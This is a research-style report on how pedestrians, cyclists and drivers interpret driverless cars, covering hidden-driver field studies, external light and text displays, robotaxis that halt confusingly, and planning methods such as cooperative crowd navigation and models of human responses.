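De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, note that darkness, sunglasses and glare on the windscreen often hide a driver's eyes, yet people cross anyway. But they also cite more recent research that found eye contact to be important, and they argue that unclear motion causes a large share of today's accidents between pedestrians and vehicles. If they are right about the accidents, the motion of human-driven cars is a less dependable signal than the smooth crossings suggest.

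Pedestrians also use eye contact to pressure drivers into stopping and to confirm that drivers have seen them. Rothenbücher and colleagues describe a field experiment in which more drivers stopped for pedestrians who stared at them. Trying to pressure a machine this way is pointless. As they put it, "We do not need to give robots 'the look.'" But a pedestrian has just as much reason to want confirmation that a driverless car has seen her.

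The Dutch road safety institute SWOV (2016) reviewed the few studies then available and found that pedestrians and cyclists were generally cautious around automated vehicles and appreciated signals showing that the car had detected them and what it would do next. This doesn't directly contradict Moore and colleagues, because someone can want an acknowledgement and still cross safely without one.

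An experiment with cyclists helps to explain how both sides could be right. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024) had 37 people cycle past an approaching Toyota four times on the Delft campus, with the driver hidden on two of the passes. Only 11 mentioned the missing driver when asked afterwards what they had noticed. The researchers then told the cyclists that the car was sometimes driverless and asked them to report, on four more passes, whether anyone was at the wheel. They were right in 127 of 136 recorded passes. They also looked at the car for 45% of the last ten seconds, up from 27% before, and slowed down slightly more.

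So people can see whether there is a driver, but most don't check unless they have a reason to. A confusing movement is one such reason, as the two people who walked around the car at Stanford showed. Eye contact could then be rare in ordinary crossings, where the car's motion is clear, but still valuable in the few where it isn't. Berge and colleagues similarly suggest that cyclists and pedestrians may turn to the driver when they feel they need more information, which they won't be able to do with a driverless car.

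### Crossing without understanding

The hidden-driver studies show that people will cross in front of a car that appears to have no driver, but crossing alone does not establish that they understand what the car is going to do.

In Moore and colleagues' study, the car stopped for people at the crosswalk, so a pedestrian who ignored its motion and simply assumed that cars stop at crosswalks would have crossed too. To show that people were judging from the car's motion whether it would yield, a study would need to include approaches in which it was not going to yield and check that people then held back, but researchers cannot drive at unsuspecting pedestrians to test this.

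A pedestrian might also make an assumption about self-driving cars in general. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues suggested that people might expect such a car always to yield and would therefore accept a smaller gap when crossing in front of it. In their experiment, the smallest gap that people would accept did not differ significantly between a car with a "self-driving" sign and an ordinary one. But one of the Stanford pedestrians did reason along these lines, saying that with nobody at the wheel "there are no human errors, there are just car sensors". Someone who trusts the technology in this way may cross confidently without working out what the particular car in front of her is going to do.

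Low speed also lowers the confidence that a person needs. The pedestrian in the opening example had to be almost certain that the car would stop because a collision would do so much harm. Being hit by a car that has just started to roll is usually less serious. If it is a tenth as bad, she can accept ten times the chance of being hit. Her decision to walk in front of a stopped car at a car park exit is therefore weak evidence that she would trust the same car as it approached at 50 kilometres an hour.

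Moore and colleagues ran their study in everyday traffic, which answers the objection that these studies only observed students and engineers on a campus. The Stanford interviews are more open to that objection. Rothenbücher and colleagues acknowledge that people in Silicon Valley may be unusually interested in automation, and that people who enjoyed the encounter may have been more willing to talk. Novelty could distort the results in either direction, since it made some people forgiving or playful and others frightened. Pedestrians in Colima were also cautious, so we can't assume that people everywhere will walk in front of such a car.

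The people who never noticed the missing driver are the hardest to interpret. They are good evidence that a pedestrian can cross without seeing a driver's face. But as far as they knew, they were crossing in front of an ordinary car with a person in it, so they had no reason to wonder how a machine would behave. Moore and colleagues, quoted by Berge and colleagues, thought that "without the props, it is likely few would have noticed" the empty seat.

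Some of the 24 people at Stanford who reported no driver may not have seen an empty seat, and might have said the same of any car with glare on its windscreen. Berge and colleagues cite an experiment by Hensch and colleagues in which 79% of participants correctly said that a car had no driver, but only 52% recognised the driver when there was one, presumably because of glare.

There is also some direct evidence that a stopping car's motion alone can leave pedestrians unsure whether it will yield. Moore, Currano and Sirkin (2020), in *Sound Decisions*, used the hidden-driver method to test synthetic engine sounds, and pedestrians reported that the car's intention to yield was clearer with an added sound than without one.

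The most serious limitation is that a person was driving. The costume hid his face and hands, but he still saw pedestrians and braked as a human driver would. Rothenbücher and colleagues trained him to behave as they imagined a self-driving car might, because they knew of no standard for how such cars drive. The studies therefore test what happens when pedestrians can't see the driver, but hardly test the effects of handing the driving to software. With a hidden driver, pedestrians don't encounter a car that stops suddenly because its software mistook a plastic bag for a child, or one that waits in the road for instructions from a remote operator.

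## Lights, words and faces on the outside of the car

A pedestrian who looks for a driver's face usually wants to know whether he has seen her, whether he is giving way and, once he has stopped, when he will set off again. An external display could give her the same information about a driverless car. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent filed in 2013 and now owned by the robotaxi firm Waymo, describes the basic idea. The car's sensors detect someone about to cross, its computer determines how to respond, and the car then notifies her of what it is doing or will do. It might use an electronic sign, lights, a loudspeaker or some physical signalling device.

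Designers have since tried all of these and more. According to de Winter and Dodou, a survey had found 70 designs by mid-2019, and designers have produced cars that talk, smile or have googly eyes.

### What to tell people

A display can report the car's state (a computer is driving), its awareness (it has detected you) or its intention (it is giving way). It can also give an instruction, such as "WALK". De Winter and Dodou report that human-factors experts advise against such instructions, as does ISO 23049:2018, an international document on these displays.

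This is because a car has much better information about its own plans than about anyone else's. "Giving way" describes only the car displaying it, while "WALK" implies that the whole road is safe to cross, which is false if a human-driven car in the next lane isn't stopping. The Highway Code's advice to drivers not to wave pedestrians across makes sense for the same reason.

People understand instructions such as "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" quickly and with little confusion. Some researchers therefore argue that a car could safely show them whenever it can establish that the road is clear, as a pedestrian light does. But a pedestrian light can safely show green because the same system shows red to the traffic, whereas a car cannot stop the car in the next lane.

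It is also easy to write an ambiguous message. "GO" might mean that the pedestrian should go, or that the car is about to go and the pedestrian should wait. Experiments have found similar confusion over arrows and red lamps.

People who know the language need no training to understand words on a car, but words demand focused attention, and people on a street may speak many languages. In *Crowdsourced assessment of 227 text-based eHMIs for a crossing scenario*, Bazilinskyy, Dodou and De Winter (2022) collected ratings of 227 messages, and Spanish speakers found the Spanish ones more compelling than the English ones. Lights avoid the language problem, but people have to learn what they mean, and some have mistaken strips of lights for sensors. Many designers choose cyan because it is neither red nor green, but some shades look green, and a pedestrian may take that as permission to cross.

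A truthful message about the car's intention can still mislead when several people see it. Suppose a car is giving way to a woman at a crossing, and a man on the same pavement, twenty metres nearer the car, also reads its "giving way" message. If he thinks the message is meant for him and steps out, the car may be unable to stop in time. "Stopping" would be safer because it doesn't specify whom the car is stopping for, but then he has to work that out himself. A car could show its message on one side only, though that wouldn't separate two people on the same pavement. De Winter and Dodou suggest sending each pedestrian a personal message through augmented reality, which would help only people wearing the equipment.

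### A smiling car in Nottingham

In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) used the hidden-driver method to test three displays on the road. They drove a Nissan Leaf around the University of Nottingham campus, over three zebra crossings and one unmarked place where people often cross, and gave way to everyone. A second researcher, who looked like a robotaxi passenger, operated the displays from the back seat.

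One display was a cartoon face on the bonnet. Its eyes moved from side to side. When somebody was waiting, the eyes stopped on that person's side of the road, the mouth smiled and a speech bubble read "I am giving way". Another display showed a picture of a car with the words "giving way". The most abstract was a strip of lights above the windscreen, on which a simple "eye" moved back and forth and then blinked to show that the car was yielding. The researchers also drove the car with no display.

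Cameras recorded 520 pedestrians, and 64 people filled in a survey. Of the 23 respondents who had mainly seen the face, 15 found its message clear, as did 14 of the 23 who had mainly seen the car symbol. Of the 18 who had mainly seen the blinking strip, 15 found it unclear. Respondents gave the face the highest average liking score, 4.1 out of 5, but the differences in liking were not statistically significant.

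Few people seem to have used any of the displays to decide whether to cross. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting at the roadside, 17 noticed the display before deciding and only 10 said it had influenced them. Of the 62 answers about the most important piece of information, 25 were the car's speed, 18 its distance from the crossing and 10 the display. But when respondents were asked what else they would expect a future driverless car to communicate, about 70% of the answers were gestures, lights, sounds, eye contact or text.

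So people relied on the car's motion but asked for signals. The wording of the questions may partly explain this, because asking what a car should "communicate" invites people to think of signals. Even then, the most common answer was the car's speed or behaviour. The car also gave way every time, so nobody needed the display to find out whether it would.

The face may have slowed pedestrians down. People took 8.5 seconds on average to cross in front of it, compared with 7.6 seconds with no display, and they looked at the car for 2.9 seconds instead of 1.9. Large and colleagues put this down to curiosity, as some people stopped to take photographs. Crowding could also explain it. The team gave each display the same amount of time on the road, but 276 pedestrians met the face and only 99 met the car without a display, so the crossings were much busier when the face was showing.

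Critics object that artificial eyes can look at only one person at a time. Large and colleagues reply that people seldom make this complaint about human drivers. That is fair, although drivers who look at someone don't usually also display a written message that they are giving way.

Other trials in real traffic have also found that people can like a display without noticing it or finding the vehicle easier to understand. De Winter and Dodou describe a trial in a busy urban area, after which pedestrians said they hadn't noticed the car's light strip, though most liked the idea. In a trial of an automated shuttle, 17 of 30 people called its display necessary and 8 called it helpful, but only 16 said it had made the shuttle easier to understand or predict.

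### When the display and the motion disagree

Displays have helped more in experiments where people saw them before the car's motion was clear. In a virtual-reality study by De Clercq and colleagues, summarised by de Winter and Dodou, 28 people held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The car began to brake 35 metres away, and its display signalled this at 50, 35 or 20 metres. People felt safe sooner with a display than without one, and the effect was largest when the display changed at 50 metres, before the car had started to slow. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance", because a human driver has no standard signal for "I am going to brake in a moment".

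In *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021) combined display messages on a yielding car with different ways of driving. The display helped most when the car was going slowly enough not to be an obvious threat but fast enough to leave doubt about whether it would stop. When the message contradicted the car's movement, people relied on the movement. Dey and colleagues concluded that pedestrians don't trust such displays blindly.

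Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, found that many of them do after some practice. Sixty people each met 50 approaching cars in a simulator at the University of Leeds, a room where they could walk across a projected street. The researchers told them that a pulsing band of light meant the car was yielding. The car yielded the first 18 times they saw the light, but the 19th time it kept going at 30 miles an hour.

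The researchers excluded seven people who repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not stopping. Of the other 53, 35% were on the road when the car reached them. These same people had almost never been on the road when a car without the light drove past.

The timing helps reconcile the two results. The false signal appeared when the car was 38 metres away, less than three seconds from the pedestrian. A car that was going to yield would also have been just starting to brake at about that distance, so the car's motion did not yet contradict the light. People who set off at once were already in the road when they discovered the contradiction, and some managed to step back. Relying on the car's motion when the light is wrong is safe only if the motion becomes clear in time.

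An early signal saves the most time because the pedestrian can't yet see the car slowing, but that also means she has no way to check the signal.

A pedestrian would also need far more experience with a display to justify relying on it than anyone in the simulator had. In the example at the start of this report, the pedestrian should step out only if the chance that the car will keep going is below one in ten thousand. Eighteen correct signals cannot establish that. She would need to see about 30,000 in a row to be 95% confident. A real pedestrian will therefore have to rely on somebody else's testing. The participants had more reason to rely on the light, because the researchers had told them what it meant and a virtual car could not hurt them.

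Trust fell to about 2 out of 10 after the failure and then recovered almost immediately. Kaleefathullah and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Holländer and colleagues found much the same when a car showed a green walking symbol but kept going, or a "halt" symbol but stopped. This quick recovery suggests that one false signal may not make people careful for long.

One encouraging result came from varying when the light came on. For half of the Leeds group, it normally came on a second before the car braked, and for the other half a second after. When the light failed a second time, some of the people used to the late light were on the road as the car passed, but none of those used to the early light were. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suspect that the early-light group had learned to treat the light as a warning to watch for braking.

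### A light meant for somebody else

A display can mislead even when it works properly. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) put 30 people in a virtual street with a queue at a traffic light just beyond them. An approaching car slowed either to let the pedestrian cross or to join the queue, and showed the same signal in both cases. The signal was either an unfamiliar cyan light band or flashing headlights, which British drivers commonly use to give way although the Highway Code doesn't approve this use.

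The researchers looked closely at crossings that began while the car was between 6 and 39 metres away, where its purpose was hardest to judge:

| | No signal | Cyan band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car yielding to the pedestrian | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Car slowing for the traffic light | 11% | 7% | 17% |

People could partly distinguish the two kinds of slowing by motion alone, since they crossed about twice as often when the car was yielding. The headlights made them more willing to cross in both cases and led to more collisions than the cyan band did. People already have a convention for reading a familiar signal, so it is persuasive and does more harm when it is false. Participants became more cautious as the trials went on and stopped relying only on the signals.

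A car that shows "giving way" whenever it brakes will keep producing this error. The display has to depend on both why the car is slowing and who is likely to read the message, and the car's software often has only the first piece of information.

### Displays that wait for a disagreement

Showing messages less often can reduce the number of false and distracting ones. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that lights up only when the pedestrian and the car seem to have incompatible plans.

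To guess what the pedestrian will do, the system asks how much she would have to change speed to reach the point of conflict at the same moment as the car. If the car is T seconds from that point, and she is d metres from it and walking at speed v, the acceleration she would need is:

a = 2(d − vT) / T²

Suppose the car is two seconds away and she is walking at 1.5 metres a second. If she is 1 metre from the point, *a* is −1, so she would have to slow down to meet the car and is on course to go first. If she is 6 metres away, *a* is 1.5, so she would have to speed up to meet it and will probably let it pass. Sun and colleagues used drone recordings of 275 real encounters to learn where the dividing line falls, and did the same from the car's side.

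They then turn each party's position relative to its line into a number between 0 and 1. If we read these numbers as the chances that each will go first, the system's "cooperation score" is the chance that exactly one of them will. The display stays dark when the score is at least 0.9 and lights up when both parties seem to be waiting or both seem to be going.

In a virtual-reality test with 32 people, encounters in which the car yielded took an average of 10.1 seconds with no display, 8.8 seconds with a display that lit up at a fixed 25 metres, and 7.6 seconds with the adaptive display. People also spent less time looking at the car. The adaptive display came on in only 17 of the 32 trials in which the car did not yield. It came on in every trial in which the car yielded, so its advantage in those trials must have come from when it appeared.

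The design's weakness is that it gives pedestrians instructions, "WALK" and "DON'T WALK". In the yielding test, the automated car displayed "WALK" while a human-driven car was approaching in the opposite lane, which is the situation that worries opponents of instructions. A dark display is also ambiguous. It is meant to show that everyone agrees, but a pedestrian could equally conclude that the car hasn't detected her or that the display is broken.

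### One light for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

Most studies of displays involve one pedestrian and one car. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested each of its 40 participants in virtual reality as a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver. The automated car had a cyan band on all four sides that pulsed slowly when the car was yielding, and nobody told the participants what it meant.

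Whether they were driving, cycling or walking, people felt safer with the light, trusted the car more and found the task less demanding. Average trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 on a five-point scale. Behaviour changed less consistently. With the light, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner and cyclists 1.4 seconds later, but it had no significant effect on how long pedestrians took.

The drivers may have benefited because of the situation they were in. They met two other cars at a junction where German priority rules required each of the three cars to wait for another. The display broke this deadlock by showing that the automated car would let the participant go. Cyclists already had priority over cars turning across their path, so the light may only have given them something extra to look at.

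Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups. The ratings in their experiment support this, but the automated car yielded to the participant in every scenario. A band visible from every side is the design most likely to make the wrong person think the car is yielding to them, and the experiment did not test for this mistake.

### Words on a robot dog

Roboticists face the same choice between motion and added signals. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared motion with lights, sound and text on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. In their online study, 210 people watched short videos of the robot near pedestrians and predicted what it would do next.

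| Signal | Correct predictions | 
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body motion, such as leaning or crouching | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Spoken words | about 82% |
| Written words | about 88% |

An accuracy of 14% is about what guessing would achieve with six answers to choose from. Body motion tripled accuracy, but people felt slightly less confident than they did with no signal. They were getting useful information without realising that it was reliable. Two signals that agreed did not make people more accurate than a single explicit signal.

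The study's conditions favoured words. A robot that displayed "TURNING LEFT" nearly gave viewers the wording of the correct answer, and the videos enlarged the display so that viewers could read it. A person on a noisy pavement, or behind the robot, would have a harder task. Cohen and colleagues also did not optimise the body motions to be legible, so motion could probably do better than 44%.

### Signals now in use

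The displays on real cars are more modest than those in the laboratory. Waymo's robotaxis show a rider's initials on a roof-dome display so that she can find her car, and Waymo has also used the display to show pedestrians that the car is yielding. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lamps that light up while its Drive Pilot system is driving. The engineering body SAE International recommends turquoise in its guidance on such lamps, and Large and colleagues chose blue-green for their displays because a draft ISO standard used that colour.

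Turquoise lamps show only the car's state. A police officer can tell from them that the person looking at his phone behind the wheel isn't driving, but a pedestrian can't tell whether the car will stop for her. The lamps could even mislead her if she believes that computer-driven cars always stop. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite a study of a similar status display in which some participants worried that people would trust the car too much and pay less attention.

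Standards so far specify little about messages. ISO 23049:2018 calls for signals that are noticeable without being distracting, but de Winter and Dodou point out that it doesn't explain how to achieve this or what the signals should look like. Its most useful suggestion may be that a car stopped at a crossing could show drivers behind it that someone is walking in front, so they know why they must not overtake.

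### Are displays necessary?

De Winter and Dodou give three arguments against displays: pedestrians already manage by relying on the car's motion, designers cannot agree on a design, and displays can distract, confuse or create too much trust. They also give five arguments in favour and leave the question open.

The lack of agreement is the weakest of the three objections, because brake lights and indicators also had to become standard before everyone understood them. But it is a good reason for manufacturers not to invent their own signals, since a pedestrian who has learned one company's pulsing light may misread another's.

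The reply that people want displays is not very strong either, since many people approved of displays they had not noticed. Accident data give a somewhat better reason to worry about relying on motion alone. In a European study of 56 junction crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, 36 of the pedestrians and cyclists had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for instance by assuming that the driver had seen them. But a car that reliably detected them and braked would prevent many such crashes without any display.

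More expressive driving doesn't always solve the problem either. In an experiment with 1,104 people, a car moved sideways in its lane to show whether it would stop. This had only a small effect, and few people understood it. Many thought the car was avoiding them or that something had gone wrong. A movement meant to make a car's intentions clearer can make the car less predictable, as when a robot arm swings too far.

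The case for displays is strongest when a car has nearly stopped. In an online study, Onkhar and colleagues found that eye contact makes little difference when a car is far away but makes people much more willing to cross when the car is slowing down or waiting. Dey and colleagues found displays most helpful at about the same range. Motion is least informative there, because a car creeping towards a crossing may be about to stop or go. A display can help with little risk of overtrust, as long as the car actually stops.

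Earlier messages can save more time, but they are harder to justify because a pedestrian who acts on one is relying for her safety on motion she can't yet see. A manufacturer could make that reliance reasonable by having the car show the message only once it has committed to stopping for her, and keep that commitment even if its plans change. Starting to brake at the same moment would let her check the message against the car's motion, but would lose some of the time the early message was supposed to save.

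## Self-driving cars that stop without showing why

A stopped car can still mislead people, because stopping alone doesn't show whom the car has stopped for or how long it will wait. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023), in *The Halting problem*, looked for such misunderstandings in 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), the researchers used YouTube because companies treat their cars' performance on the road as a trade secret. Enthusiasts filmed the videos from the back seat while trying out the cars.

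The researchers studied individual sequences in depth instead of counting events. In this kind of analysis, a researcher replays a few seconds of video many times, writes down who did what and when, and treats each person's move as evidence of how they understood the move before it. For example, if a pedestrian waves a slowing car on, she has evidently taken the slowing as an offer to let her cross.

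The method can show that a misunderstanding happened and how it developed, but not how common such events are, because people choose which rides to film and upload and may favour either impressive or embarrassing ones. A camera also doesn't record the software's calculations, so any account of why a car stopped is partly guesswork.

### The family at the kerb

In one video, a family of four waits at the kerb to cross a residential street in the United States, at a spot with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops right next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, the car starts to move, and they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat rolls down the window and yells, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

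When the car slowed, the adults could reasonably infer that it was offering to let them cross, and they waved to decline. A human driver would normally have responded by driving on or by insisting that they go first, and the car's stop looks like insisting.

The wait then made that reading more convincing. Suppose that when the car stops, the adults think it is equally likely to be letting them cross or to have stopped for another reason. A driver who is letting them cross will keep waiting, while one who stopped for another reason will soon drive off, because the adults have just waved the car on. If the second kind of driver has a 70% chance of staying put through each second, the chance of staying for all 11 seconds is 0.7¹¹, or about 2%. By Bayes' rule, the adults should now be 98% sure that the car is letting them cross.

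That reasoning works for human drivers but not for a self-driving car that may stay stopped much longer for no visible reason. If the chance of staying stopped through each second is 98% instead of 70%, the same 11 seconds should leave the adults only 56% sure.

The car's side of the encounter is harder to reconstruct. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, explains that self-driving systems sort what they detect into broad categories, so someone marching in a demonstration and someone running for a bus are both simply pedestrians. Such a system could easily miss the meaning of a wave. It would register four pedestrians who might step into the road, which is a good reason to stop. When they had still not stepped out after 11 seconds, there was some reason to predict that they would stay put. The wait could therefore have led the family and the car's software each to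 predict that the other would not move.

The car probably broke no law by stopping, and it hit nobody. The hidden driver at Stanford caused similar confusion by rolling forward on purpose, but nobody planned this car's false start. A "giving way" sign would have made things worse unless the car had also committed to waiting until the family was across. A passenger shouted an explanation only after the family had jumped back, and an empty robotaxi would have had nobody inside to explain.

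### A slow driver and a misplaced cone

The videos also show cars stopping in what Brown calls the most banal of situations, such as when another driver is slow to enter a four-way stop. At these American junctions, every driver must stop, and whoever arrived first goes first. People follow the rule loosely. Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016) describes drivers rolling in too far, or inching forward at the wrong moment and stopping again.

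Suppose a driver arrives just before a self-driving car and then hesitates. The car waits because it is her turn. But a stationary car could be waiting for her or about to go, and if she can't tell which, she hesitates longer, which gives the car more reason to wait. Two human drivers would usually settle this with a glance or a gesture.

Drivers sometimes settle who goes next by breaking the turn-taking rule. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* describes "piggybacking", in which a driver crosses out of turn alongside another car that is already holding up the cross traffic. Engineers found this fairly easy to program because their car already tracked the queue and could tell whether its path was clear. A hesitant driver's intentions are much harder to express in terms of queue order and clear paths.

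In another of Brown's examples, a car stops because a traffic cone is slightly out of place. A driver behind can see the cone but probably won't think of it as a reason to stop, so she may look for another reason that doesn't exist.

Brown says that stopping was the cars' most common response to unusual situations in the recordings. Software that lacks human judgement must either guess or fall back on an action that seems safe, such as stopping. But stopping is much less safe when the car is in front of a fire engine. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) carried a post describing six cars from the robotaxi company Cruise that had stopped at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes. Traffic came to a standstill and, according to the post, people "didn't know what to do".

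A fallback can also do harm when the car starts moving again. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle detected a collision and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but a human driver would have known that the person was still there.

### Why a planner freezes

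Roboticists had already found that a robot might stop when a person would keep going, because its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe once the surroundings become complicated enough. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

Self-driving cars stop partly because their planners can't predict exactly where people will go. Suppose a planner has a pedestrian's exact position, but its estimate of her speed towards or away from the road has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres a second. After *t* seconds, the standard deviation of her predicted position is 0.5*t* metres, and the range that contains her with 95% probability is about 2*t* metres wide. After four seconds, the range is about 8 metres wide, which is wider than many two-lane streets. If the car must stay out of this range, it may have nowhere to go. Tracking her for longer doesn't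 necessarily help, because each new prediction spreads out in the same way.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can get stuck even if it predicts everyone's path perfectly. If its planner treats those paths as fixed, each additional person leaves less space, and in a dense enough crowd no acceptable path remains. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor this way, even though they would move apart for someone coming towards them. In one cafeteria run, a robot that didn't expect people to make room drove into a wall while trying to get out of their way.

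Trautman's remedy is to predict everybody's paths together, with the robot as one of the group. The model starts with the probability of each path taken separately. It then multiplies in a factor for every pair of travellers at every moment:

1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much room they need, and α sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of *h* and 0.99 at 3*h*. Combinations in which paths come close together therefore become very unlikely. The robot follows its own part of the most likely combination, in which the people and the robot each bend their paths a little for the other.

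In the joint model, the robot goes around someone who keeps walking straight ahead, because her movement gradually outweighs the assumption that she will cooperate. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that everyone gives way to the robot, because it would produce an "obnoxious robot", and possibly a dangerous one.

Trautman tested the planners in 488 runs through a Caltech dining hall at busy times. With nearly one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Cameras above the hall tracked everyone's position, and the robot was small and slow. A car has to be much surer that people will make room, because a mistake can do much more harm.

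Freezing also leaves other people with more work. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) describes a simulated head-on encounter in which an over-cautious planner stopped the robot almost immediately, and the human did most of the avoiding. Another planner turned the robot aside, but not early or clearly enough, so the human swayed back and forth before passing. Robots that stop among travellers in airports leave people with much the same work.

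It isn't clear how many of the halts on YouTube happened for this reason. A frozen planner could plausibly explain why the car beside the family stopped, since several people were near its path. The halt at the misplaced cone looks more like a failure to recognise that an odd object didn't matter, which better predictions of human movement would not fix.

### Planning with the human's response in the model

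In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue that a car that only predicts where others will go and keeps out of their way tends to drive in a "defensive and opaque" manner. Their car also takes into account how each of its possible actions would change what a human driver does.

The model, which Sadigh and colleagues set out on a poster, has two steps. Let *x* be the current positions and speeds, u_R the car's planned movements over a short period, and u_H the human's. The human is assumed to choose the best response to the car's plan, judged by a reward function R_H:

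u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The car then chooses the plan with the highest reward for itself, R_R, given that response:

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

The researchers estimated R_H from examples of human driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would explain people's actions. The car starts carrying out its plan, observes what happens and plans again.

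When changing lanes, a planner that treated the human's car as a moving obstacle merged behind it, while the new planner merged ahead because it predicted that the human would brake. At a four-way stop, the new planner reversed slightly and the human went first, although nobody had programmed a signal for "after you". Dragan, one of the researchers, told Nextgov that the car had learned from motorway driving that people often speed up when they have more space, so it reversed to give the human more. Reversing also makes the other driver less likely to think the car is about to enter the junction.

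A follow-up paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), describes a car that learns about a particular driver as it goes. Its planner gives extra reward to actions that should reduce its uncertainty about her, such as whether she is paying attention. As a result, the car may inch forward at a junction, which signals that it intends to go and lets it learn from her reaction whether it can.

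User studies suggest that such cars can influence real people in the intended way, but the method assumes that people can already read the car's immediate plan. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) explains that the car decides on a trajectory and the human computes a best response to it, which requires her to know the trajectory. The family did not have that information when the car stood beside them. The assumption is more reasonable for a reversing car, whose movement shows what it will do in the next second or two, than for a stationary car, which shows very little.

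The human in the model also never tries to influence the car, whereas real pedestrians and drivers do so all the time, as the family did by waving. Sadigh simplified the model this way partly because the full two-player game was too hard to compute and partly because people in everyday tasks tend not to behave as game theory predicts. She also warns that a robot relying on an inaccurate model of people can endanger them.

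Reversing is a limited remedy. It could cause a collision if somebody is close behind, and Nextgov points out that it may be unnecessary if the other driver was about to go anyway. A cyclist waiting behind the car might feel threatened by a move meant to let the driver across the junction go first. The same method can also put pressure on people. In one of Sadigh and colleagues' demonstrations, the car blocked two lanes to make a driver move into a third. This comes close to Trautman's obnoxious robot, although the model at least gives the driver preferences of her own.

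### Gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping

Brown and other field researchers started from human traffic rather than from a planner. They suggest that designers consider five elements of a car's movement: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users can combine these to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences.

A driver can offer someone the way by slowing early and leaving a gap, and the other driver can accept by speeding up into it. A driver beside a line of traffic can ask for a space by indicating, and can make the request more pressing by moving towards the edge of the lane. The meaning of these signals depends on how they are combined and on what the other person has just done. For instance, slowing down after someone has waved you on means something different from slowing down as you first approach them.

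The car beside the family handled several of these elements badly. It stopped right next to them, whereas a driver giving way would normally stop further back and leave room to cross in front. When they waved, it could have picked up speed to show that it would go first, or waited until they had crossed.

The five elements don't determine which of these a car should do, because it would first have to understand the wave. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) quotes Brown as saying that driving slowly or quickly to show one's intentions is a fundamental skill, but that computers still struggle with the social interaction involved.

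### Stoppages in a growing fleet

Even rare misunderstandings become frequent when there are enough cars. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. If one ride in ten thousand included a confusing stop, there would be about five a day in California alone. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by August and that its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared to handle.

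*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found Waymo's cars had disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's data show that its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries, but a car can avoid hitting people and still get in their way. *Driverless Waymo Pulled Over in Miami*, published by Guessing Headlights, relays a report from the television station KTLA that a police officer in Miami pulled over a Waymo that kept stopping in the road, sometimes in the middle of traffic.

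Such reports don't show whether each car is stopping more often. A larger fleet would produce more incidents even if the cars were improving, and Waymo has made its cars drive more assertively.

Some cars have had the opposite problem of not staying stopped. Waymo filed two voluntary recalls on 19 November 2026. One concerned intersections where someone is directing traffic by hand, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles and that some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An officer who holds up a hand and sees a car stop will naturally conclude that it is obeying her. If it then drives off, she is, although the law is clearly on her side, in much the same position as the family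 at the kerb.

### Advice to the public

Cities have begun telling people how to behave around these cars. The City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (March 2026) asks cyclists to ride predictably and signal their turns, and says marked crosswalks are still the safest place for pedestrians to cross. It tells drivers to leave the cars some space and warns that one may stop if its sensors detect "something odd". It also tells people not to approach or touch a driverless car, because it might suddenly start moving again.

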